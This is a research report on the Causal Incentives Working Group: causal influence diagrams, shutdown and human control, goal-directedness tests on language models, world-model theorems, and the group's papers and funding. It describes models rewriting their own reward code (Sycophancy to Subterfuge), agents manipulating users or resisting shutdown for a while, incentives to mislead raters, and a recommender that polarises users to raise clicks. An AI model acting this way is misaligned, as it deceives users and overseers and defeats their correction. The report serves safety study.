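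Carey and Everitt themselves propose maximising any reward subject to the three conditions. This is guaranteed to work whenever some policy meets the conditions, but vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the user. A designer who could specify that could have the agent maximise it directly, and corrigibility is meant to protect people when designers specify it wrongly. They acknowledge this problem and suggest approximations. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the user, researchers could look inside the system for signs of lying, and training could penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, since the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

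The definition also allows some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user would still let it continue because the overall effect is good. Soares and colleagues had ruled out attempts to manipulate, which is a condition on the agent's intentions. Carey and Everitt defined control by behaviour because outsiders can test it without access to the system's internals. The later definition of intention might help to rule out such manipulation, although applying it would face the same difficulties as the GPT-4 test.

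*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker standard than shutdown instructability. It counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if the agent's policy eventually takes it to a shutdown state. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shut down later, and that shutdown instructability rules out both. It uses the weaker standard to study when an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a new one.

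## What does the analysis say about models that have been trained?

The working group defines an incentive in terms of the best policy for a given score, but training may produce a policy that is far from the best. A diagram can therefore show that a recommender would gain by changing its readers' opinions even if the trained recommender does not do so. Everitt and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their method in 2019. They called the assumption of perfect rationality almost always unrealistic, but kept it because rational behaviour is the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent.

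That defence works only if a system that improves gets better at pursuing the score in the diagram, which some researchers doubt.

### Reward and what a model pursues

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out this doubt in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust a network's weights. When an action leads to a high reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and that computation need not involve the reward. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may end up with habits like "go to rubbish" and "carry it to the bin", but no goal involving the program that computes its reward. A diagram of its training would still show a path from its actions through that program to its reward.

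In one small example, a CoinRun agent that had been rewarded in training for getting the coin ran past it to the end of the level.

Incentives still matter under this argument. If an agent happens to tamper during training and gets more reward for it, the algorithm reinforces the tampering, as it did when Uesato and colleagues trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning. Whether an incentive leads to behaviour therefore depends partly on what the agent tries during training, which the diagram does not show. An agent that has learned to pursue something other than its reward may also have reasons to control things that do not appear in the diagram of its training.

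### Who draws the diagram?

The 2019 paper also acknowledges that the method requires someone to know the diagram first. Everitt and his co-authors argued that people often know or can guess the rough structure of a situation, and that the analysis is quick enough to repeat for several candidate diagrams.

That is reasonable for a recommender or an admissions model, but for a language model there is no agreement even on what the nodes are. The decision could be the next word, a whole reply or a day's work with tools. The utility could be the model's error in predicting text, the score a human rater gives its reply, or the goal a user types in. These choices change the result. A model that predicts the next word of a fixed document cannot affect the document, so no path leads from its prediction through the world to its score. If a rater scores the reply, a path runs from the reply through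 the rater's beliefs to the score, and the diagram admits an incentive to mislead the rater. Developers commonly train the same model in both ways.

Everitt and colleagues described further limits of the analysis in 2019. Influence diagrams are poorly suited to situations where one event determines which later variables exist, and decision trees represent these better. An agent's incentives often depend on its beliefs, which may differ from what the diagram shows. The analysis also assumes that the agent reasons causally about its choices, as causal decision theory recommends.

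The 2019 paper partly answered the complaint that graphs overestimate incentives. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that when a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, they are dependent under almost every assignment of probabilities, and Everitt and his co-authors thought the result would probably carry over to incentives. But a dependence can exist and still be tiny, and most of Ashurst and colleagues' random models showed little or no effect.

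### Robust agents and causal models

One reply to these objections is that a capable enough agent must already contain the causal model that the analysis needs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this claim. They consider an agent that performs well after many changes to its environment, when it knows what has changed but gets no new practice. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. The doctor must assess them correctly from the first day, without experimenting.

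The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which a known utility function scores.
- The decision does not affect any of the facts that the utility depends on, as when a classifier labels an image.
- The best policy depends on how likely the various states of the environment are.
- The variables have finitely many values and include every common cause.
- The agent copes with every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, for example by fixing it or flipping it.

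Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the agent's optimal policies determine both the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. If the agent instead falls short of the best expected utility by up to δ, its policies determine an approximate model with

|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ),

where P is the true probability of a variable's value given its parents and P′ is the recovered one. The error γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Weak causal links may drop out of the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies that lose little.

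The proof uses the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for taking an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. We want to find the chance of rain, p, just by watching the agent. We tell it that someone will force the day to be dry with probability q, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. Rain then has probability (1 − q)p, and the best choice changes when this equals 0.5. If the agent stops taking the umbrella at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An agent whose expected reward can be up to 0.02 below the best possible might switch a little early or late, which would put our estimate between 0.784 and 0.816. Doubling the permitted loss roughly doubles the error. The full proof uses mixtures of this kind to recover all the probabilities and the arrows between variables.

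The theorem is limited to "almost all" environments because it does not hold in a few finely balanced ones. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but not its average, so no optimal decision depends on it.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. They recovered approximate models from imperfect policies and measured how errors in the graph and probabilities varied with the agents' losses.

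Critics of causal approaches to fairness, harm and incentives object that the necessary causal models are too hard to obtain. Richens and Everitt answer that a sufficiently capable agent has learned such a model and that people can extract it.

This answers only part of the objection. To extract the model, someone must have a list of variables and be able to intervene on each of them, and neither is available for a language model. The second assumption also seriously limits the result, because it excludes every diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive over something in the world. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such diagrams, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also requires an agent that copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, and they expect agents with narrower abilities to reveal less complete causal knowledge.

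### General agents and predictive models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the earlier restriction and let the agent's decisions affect the world. The agent moves through an environment step by step and sees its full state. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate of the transition probabilities P, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

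What the agent must be good at is following goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability, with an error of at most

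√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its success rate holds up on long enough goals. But for a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.021, twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about such rare events.

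The proof uses the agent's choices between two alternatives to work out what it has learned about its environment. Suppose a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. The agent's goal is to pull it 100 times and get either at most k openings or more than k, and its first action commits it to one alternative. A competent agent commits to "more than k" when k is 20 and to "at most k" when k is 40. It switches at about 30, so its choices reveal the 30% probability. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, which shifts the switching point by a few openings. The proof needs only n such goals, where n is the number of pulls, so an agent that can do a modest set of simple tasks must have learned enough to plan, in principle, for any other task in the same environment.

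The result does not hold for myopic agents, which optimize only for what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal myopic agent's choices provide no information about the transition probabilities.

In the experiment, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random movement. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goal the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the transition probabilities, at least in an environment this small.

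The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. It doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it plans, and it doesn't cover environments that the agent only partly observes, which include nearly every setting where people use language models. Richens and colleagues also point out that following new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. If two variables change in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one causes the other, but response incentives depend on the direction of such causal arrows.

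Both theorems are about what an agent knows, and both assume that it pursues a given utility or goal well. They therefore don't address Turner's argument, which is about what a trained model pursues.

### What past behaviour reveals

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions by an AI system an observer can rule out after the system's environment changes. They assume that the system chooses what is best according to its own causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it.

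Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed environment, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Suppose the system then treats patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The paper gives two causal models that both fit all the observations. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system has. The data only restrict the advantage that the system assigns to treatment 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

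In other cases the observer can exclude a decision because its best case is worse than the other option's worst case. Suppose that 90% of past patients already had the blood pressure that the new drug produces. Among those patients, treatment 1 worked for 80% and treatment 0 for 30%. Nothing is known about how the remaining 10% would respond at the new level. At worst, treatment 1 fails for all of them and works for 72% of patients overall. At best, treatment 0 works for all of them and for 37% of patients overall, so the system will not choose it.

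The condition is exact for interventions that fix variables at known values, so when it fails, two models fit the data but lead to different choices. Observing the system in several environments narrows the possibilities. If the system learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, its past behaviour does not narrow them at all.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. The assumption closest to Turner's point is that the system pursues the measured utility rather than a proxy it has learned to pursue instead. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, the observer can infer nothing about the system's choices in a new environment. If the proxy is good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the range for the medical AI widens from (−0.4, 0.8) to (−0.64, 0.82). Predicting a trained model's choices therefore requires evidence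 about what it has learned to pursue, and the paper does not explain how to get it.

Even when a system's utility is known, an observer can never tell from behaviour alone whether the system considers its own decisions counterfactually fair. The observer can, however, use behaviour to bound the system's beliefs about harm. Bellot and colleagues see these limits as a reason to design systems whose world models people can inspect.

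### Measuring goal-directedness

How closely do language models pursue the goals people give them? *Discovering Agents* had treated agency as a yes-or-no matter, but the working group's later measures come in degrees. Matt MacDermott and co-authors proposed in 2024 that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its behaviour. A system that tries hard and lacks the skill scores low on this measure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from skill. They define goal-directedness as

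GD = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of the model's capabilities − random return).

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that acts at random scores 0.

The tasks involve stacking simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured that well every time. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and a model that could build 17 cm towers builds 16 cm towers, it scores 0.5.

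The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while random errors and Wikipedia excerpts interfered, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each setting of three, four or five blocks.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even though the tasks were easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a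 little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Their evidence comes from one kind of environment and from models that developers have since replaced. When a model does worse on a whole task than its results on the subtasks predict, the method attributes the shortfall to lack of effort, though the model might instead have failed to see how the subtasks fit together. The researchers judged from the logs that this was rare, although on three of the tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

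The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring early to keep its answer short, and it would then count as less goal-directed even though it is pursuing another goal.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their objections are technical and target the 2024 definition. For example, in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so the definition can't distinguish aimless wandering from an optimal search. They accept that measuring effort relative to capability could in theory deal with several of these cases.

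Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual objection is harder to answer. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might have the goal of getting that piece, any cheese, or food in general, or of claiming the cheese now and eating it later. Every added detail defines a new goal, and many of these goals fit the mouse's behaviour so far. On their view, the researcher measures how well one chosen description fits the system. A related problem arises when several agents respond to one another. Multi-agent diagrams can represent this, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that solving them becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows.

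This is the problem of choosing variables again. The measurements are still useful because a description that keeps predicting behaviour in new situations is worth having, even if another would predict it equally well. But a model's score for one goal is weak evidence about what else it might pursue, and Bellot and colleagues' results on proxies also suggest this.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, respond to such doubts by examining the model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, choosing one move at a time with the whole grid in view. The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid,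 or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

A useless key influenced the model's moves. When the model needed a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. No diagram of the task as set would have included this attraction to keys.

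The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to find out how the model represented the grid. Before the model began to reason, the probes identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly, and they tended to place the model and the goal near their true positions but not exactly on them. Averaged over all conditions, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the grid that the probes recovered. This suggests that many of its errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

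That evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The recovered grids explained the model's moves less well overall than the real grids did. Matching improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes chance matches more likely. When they altered the model's activity to test whether it caused the moves, the moves changed only if they altered every layer at once.

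### From incentive to tampering

The most direct test of the theory is whether models tamper with their own scoring when they could gain by it. Agents in DeepMind's own experiments had learned to tamper, but in settings where training repeatedly rewarded it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models would tamper without being trained to. They first trained the models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear and moving on to more blatant cheating. They then gave the models a chance to edit the code that computed their reward. Models that had been through the whole series sometimes rewrote the code, though in fewer than 1% of trials. Training the models not to cheat on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

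A diagram of the last setting would contain the same path through the reward code on every trial, but the models seldom took it. Their earlier training affected how often they did, which supports Turner's view that a model's behavior depends on the habits its training has strengthened. The result also shows that those habits can spread from flattery to tampering.

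## Who wrote the papers, and where did they appear?

Tom Everitt of DeepMind is an author of 18 of the 20 papers listed on the Causal Incentives Working Group's website in April 2025. Ryan Carey is an author of eight, and none of the other 24 authors has more than four. Everitt is at the centre of the programme, working with a changing set of colleagues at DeepMind and at universities, chiefly Oxford and Imperial College London. DeepMind researchers led most of the papers up to 2021, and university researchers led most of those published in 2023.

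### The twenty papers

Earlier sections discussed most of these papers, but four need a word here:

- Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams of existing proposals for building safe AI.
- Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, brought subgames into the diagrams.
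- James Fox and colleagues described the group's software in *PyCID* (2021).
- Fox and colleagues also wrote *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), which extends the theory of games to players who forget.

The table covers exactly the papers on the group's list, including the two drafts that *Agent Incentives* replaced. An asterisk marks an institution printed on the paper itself. The other institutions come from another paper of the same year or from the member list that Carey and colleagues showed at their July 2023 tutorial. A dash means that none of these sources gives the first author's institution at the time.

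| Year | Paper | Venue | First author | Institution | DeepMind author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Understanding Agent Incentives* | Preprint | Everitt | DeepMind* | Yes |
| 2019 | *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* | Workshop at IJCAI | Everitt | DeepMind* | Yes |
| 2020 | *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* | Workshop at AAAI | Carey | Oxford* | Yes |
| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* | AAAI | Everitt | DeepMind* | Yes |
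| 2021 | *How RL Agents Behave* | AAAI | Langlois | DeepMind, Toronto, Vector Institute* | Yes |
| 2021 | *Equilibrium Refinements* | AAMAS | Hammond | Oxford* | Yes |
| 2021 | *Reward Tampering* | *Synthese* | Everitt | DeepMind, Australian National University* | Yes |
| 2021 | *PyCID* | SciPy | Fox | Oxford | Yes |
| 2022 | *Path-Specific Objectives* | AAAI | Farquhar | – | Yes |
| 2022 | *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information* | AAAI | van Merwijk | – | Yes |
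| 2022 | *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* | AAAI | Ashurst | – | Yes |
| 2022 | *Counterfactual Harm* | NeurIPS | Richens | – | Unclear |
| 2023 | *Discovering Agents* | *Artificial Intelligence* | Kenton | – | Yes |
| 2023 | *Reasoning about Causality in Games* | *Artificial Intelligence* | Hammond | Oxford | Yes |
| 2023 | *Human Control* | UAI | Carey | Oxford | Yes |
| 2023 | *On Imperfect Recall* | TARK | Fox | Oxford | No |
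| 2023 | *Honesty Is the Best Policy* | NeurIPS | Ward | Imperial | Yes |
| 2023 | *Characterising Decision Theories* | Preprint | MacDermott | Imperial | Yes |
| 2024 | *The Reasons that Agents Act* | AAMAS | Ward | Imperial | Yes |
| 2024 | *Robust agents learn causal world models* | ICLR | Richens | Google DeepMind | Yes |

Going by first author, which is a rough guide to who led a paper, DeepMind researchers led six of the 15 papers with an institution in the table, Oxford researchers six and Imperial researchers three. Everitt, Carey and Eric Langlois are equal first authors on *Agent Incentives*, so DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto share the lead on that paper. *Discovering Agents* has no institution in the table, but at least three of its six authors (Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Richens and Everitt) have worked at DeepMind.

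Each group led work on different subjects. DeepMind researchers led the first work on incentives, the analysis of reward tampering, the study of agents whose actions a supervisor overrides, and the theorem that robust agents learn causal models. At Oxford, Lewis Hammond and Fox led the work on games, and Carey led the work on human control. At Imperial, Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott led the papers on deception, intention and decision theory. Among senior academics, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford co-wrote all four papers that Hammond or Fox led, and Francesco Belardinelli co-wrote all three from Imperial.

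DeepMind was involved in almost all of this work. *On Imperfect Recall* is the only paper on the list that clearly has no DeepMind author. *Counterfactual Harm* may be another, because it appeared in 2022 and Richens, who was at Google DeepMind by July 2023, may not have joined yet. Everitt co-authored eight of the nine papers that Oxford and Imperial researchers led, so it would be a mistake to treat the university papers as independent checks on DeepMind's.

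The list also omits some of DeepMind's own related work. Tom Everitt's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes the paper on decoupled approval and a companion paper on REALab, a platform for studying tampering. DeepMind researchers released both as preprints in November 2020. The omission is understandable, since the decoupled approval paper derives incentives from the learning algorithm and not from a diagram, but it means that the table understates DeepMind's share, especially of the experiments.

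### What DeepMind first wanted from the diagrams

Everitt studied tampering before he used causal influence diagrams. In 2016 he and Marcus Hutter, his co-author on many early papers, wrote about how to stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward signal. That year they also wrote a paper with two others about agents that rewrite their own goals. In 2017 Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a model of reinforcement learning with a corrupted reward signal. He also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* that year, and Langlois and Everitt later took their off-switch and whisky tests from it.

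The first draft of the reward tampering paper, in August 2019, had only Everitt and Hutter as authors. Kumar and Krakovna joined them for the version published in 2021.

The 2019 workshop paper used the diagrams differently, to compare many proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can outperform people at a wide range of mental tasks. The proposals were hard to compare because they used different concepts. Everitt and colleagues drew 13 diagrams, starting with ordinary reinforcement learning and ending with Eric Drexler's picture of many narrow AI services that feed into one another.

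Two of the proposals are ways to teach an agent what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback computes the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the person's own actions. The descriptions sound similar, but the arrows differ:

- In reward modelling, the person's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. The feedback also depends on what the agent has done, so a path runs from the agent's actions through the feedback to later rewards.
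- In the cooperative version, the preferences have an arrow straight to the reward. The person's actions change the world, and the agent observes those actions but never sees the reward itself.

Under the path criterion, reward modelling admits an incentive to influence the feedback. The published comparison covers only the structure of the diagrams, and the later work on tampering addresses the incentive.

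Another pair of diagrams is about a system that answers questions. Suppose it forecasts share prices and is scored on accuracy. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may go bankrupt, making the forecast correct. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong proposed scoring the system on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. In the diagram for this scoring rule, the real state of the world has no path to the score, so the system gains nothing by influencing the world. The rule is an early case of a path-specific objective.

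Everitt and his co-authors acknowledged that an agent's utility is "a kind of fiction" in many of these diagrams, because a system with fixed weights receives no reward after training stops. They argued that the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so the diagram can still predict its behaviour. Alex Turner later disputed that assumption in his essay.

### How the group formed

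The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks to humanity, announced that Carey and Everitt had founded the working group in late 2020. The institute also mentioned members from elsewhere in Oxford and from the University of Toronto. Carey, who was a research fellow at the institute at the time, dates the founding to 2021 in his curriculum vitae.

By either date, the founders were already working together. In the September 2019 version of their first paper, Everitt and colleagues thanked Carey, Langlois and Fox for discussions or comments on drafts. That year Carey also spoke at DeepMind's safety seminar and at a DeepMind workshop on AGI safety in Iceland. In January 2020 Carey and colleagues released a paper with two authors from Oxford and Toronto and two from DeepMind, though Langlois also listed DeepMind as an affiliation.

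The institute credited the group with four papers since its formation, but the paper on reward tampering had already been circulating for more than a year, and *Agent Incentives* merged two older drafts. The collaboration therefore existed before the group was founded, and the founding gave it a name and a meeting.

Carey trained as a doctor in Australia, took a master's degree in bioinformatics at Imperial, and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2018 he was an engineering intern at OpenAI and published a paper on how cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can fail to produce a corrigible agent. He returned to that problem with Everitt in *Human Control*. He began a doctorate in statistics at Oxford in 2020 and led the institute's AI safety team from 2019 to 2022. From July to October 2022 he was a research intern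 at DeepMind.

The group grew to include people who had given feedback on its earlier work. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues thanked Chris van Merwijk, Carolyn Ashurst and Silvia Chiappa, among others, for their feedback, and all three had papers at the next year's AAAI conference. Carey and Everitt co-wrote each of the group's three papers there, but neither was sole first author on any of them. Van Merwijk shared first authorship with Carey on the value of information theorem, Ashurst led the paper on fair labels, and Sebastian Farquhar led the one on path-specific objectives.

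### Meetings, teaching and software

The group is a loose association whose website invites anyone working on a related topic to write to Everitt and join the meetings. The member list at the July 2023 tutorial had 13 people, none of them from Toronto. Five were at Oxford, two each at Imperial and Google DeepMind, and one each at New York University, King's College, the University of Barcelona and University College London.

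Six of the group's 13 members have no paper on its list, and several authors on the list were not members in 2023. Legg, for instance, co-wrote four of the papers up to 2021 and none after that.

The tutorial was at that year's conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The three speakers divided the subject roughly according to their own research. Everitt explained causality and how agents generalise to new situations, Carey covered fairness, unethical influence and human control, and Fox covered agents and games. They also presented the theorem on robust agents, about half a year before Richens and Everitt released the paper. The tutorial led to a series of blog posts for a wider audience, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*.

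The members also share the PyCID library. The paper describing it is the only one on the list whose authors include Langlois, Abate, Wooldridge and both founders.

Hammond and colleagues explain how the program solves a game. It divides the diagram into subgames and starts with the innermost ones. It finds the best decision in each, treats that decision as settled, and works outwards to the whole game. When several decisions depend on one another, as in the job-market example, none can be settled first, so the program converts just that part into a game tree and passes it to Gambit, an existing game solver.

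Hammond and colleagues report that their method is never slower than solving the whole game as a single tree, and in many cases is exponentially faster. They wrote their software because plenty existed for game trees but none for games in the form of influence diagrams. The group also offers a package for drawing the diagrams in LaTeX, a typesetting system.

### Who paid

The university members had public and charitable funding. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges support from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. Langlois and Everitt acknowledge the same Canadian award number in their paper on modified actions, so the money was presumably for Langlois's doctorate.

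Hammond and Fox both had doctoral funding from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Hammond held a studentship from a doctoral training partnership, and Fox belonged to a training centre for research on autonomous machines.

None of these three papers mentions a DeepMind grant to a university. The company's visible contribution was its researchers' time and posts such as Carey's internship. This arrangement left the students free to publish on subjects of little immediate use to a company, such as Newcomb's problem. It also made the programme depend heavily on Everitt, the only person who linked nearly all the projects.

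### From workshops to journals and conferences

The first papers appeared as preprints and at workshops attached to large conferences. The 2019 workshop was on AI safety and was held at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). *Agent Incentives*, one of the group's first two papers at a main conference, appeared in 2021 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which covers all of AI. Five of the twenty papers appeared at AAAI, all in 2021 or 2022.

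Other papers appeared in more specialised venues, usually ones suited to their subject. Papers on games and on agents appeared at the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), and the one on forgetful players at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). *Human Control* appeared at UAI, where many researchers work on causal models. The tampering paper appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, and the software paper at SciPy, a conference on scientific programming in Python.

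*Discovering Agents* and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* both appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. AAAI reprinted their abstracts in 2024, according to dblp.

The table only weakly supports a division in which DeepMind sent its papers to the big machine-learning conferences and academics published in journals and at smaller meetings. Three of the papers appeared at those conferences. Richens led two of them, *Counterfactual Harm* at NeurIPS in 2022 and *Robust agents learn causal world models* at ICLR in 2024. Ward, at Imperial, led the third, on deception. *Discovering Agents*, which had several DeepMind authors, appeared in a journal. No paper that Everitt led appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR, and DeepMind's experiments on decoupled approval were still only a preprint in dblp's records of April 2024.

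The range of venues did widen. Before 2022 the group had nothing at NeurIPS or ICLR, and in 2023 its six papers were spread over four venues and a preprint. This is probably because its research questions had changed. A theorem about what a well-trained agent must have learned would clearly interest a machine-learning conference, while a test for identifying incentives from a graph is closer to the older literature on decision analysis.

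*On Imperfect Recall*, the only paper that clearly has no company author, received the best paper award at TARK in 2023. The paper on robust agents received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR in 2024.

### After the institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute, which had announced the group and employed Carey, one of the group's founders, closed in 2024. By then it had little direct part in the group's work, and the remaining projects did not visibly depend on it. Carey's fellowship had ended in July 2022, and he was continuing his doctorate in Oxford's statistics department. The other Oxford members whose funding is on record had doctoral money from a research council.

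Web pages are a poor guide to where people went next. In November 2025, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still described Carey as a research fellow at the institute, more than three years after he left it. The group's own list of papers was also out of date. In April 2025, its newest entries were from the first half of 2024, and it lacked MacDermott's 2024 paper on measuring goal-directedness and the paper on MONA.

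The members kept publishing, though, and some still worked together. In 2025, Everitt and Richens wrote with Alexis Bellot about the limits of predicting agents from their behaviour. That year Everitt also led the tests of goal-directedness in language models, and Richens led the paper on general agents and world models. Sebastian Benthall, the New York University member on the 2023 list, published his work with Alan Lujan on economic decisions in 2026.

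## What have researchers outside the group done with the method?

Researchers outside the working group have used causal influence diagrams to find risks in recommender systems, design safer agents and develop new theory. Few have applied the incentive criteria.

### User tampering in recommender systems

The group's own recommender example has one decision and three nodes. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) analyse a system closer to what companies build, which chooses many posts in a row and learns to maximise engagement over time. Such a system typically records which recent recommendations a user clicked on, and its reward depends on those records.

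A diagram that contains only recommendations, records and rewards shows no route through the user's mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two imaginary students to argue that this diagram is incomplete. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The user's real interests therefore need a node of their own, and since reading can change interests, the diagram gains the path

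recommendation → later interests → later clicks → reward.

By the path criterion, Kasirzadeh and Evans's model of a recommender system admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests. They call user tampering "learnable" if influencing those interests would also raise the expected reward. They say that a system "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend had recommendations not affected interests.

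They simulated a recommender system to see whether it would exploit this. The system recommends 30 posts to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule simplifies findings from studies of polarisation on social media.

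The system, trained with Q-learning, learned a three-phase strategy. It first showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which helped it identify their politics. It then switched to right-wing posts, which those users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already liked because no posts could polarise them.

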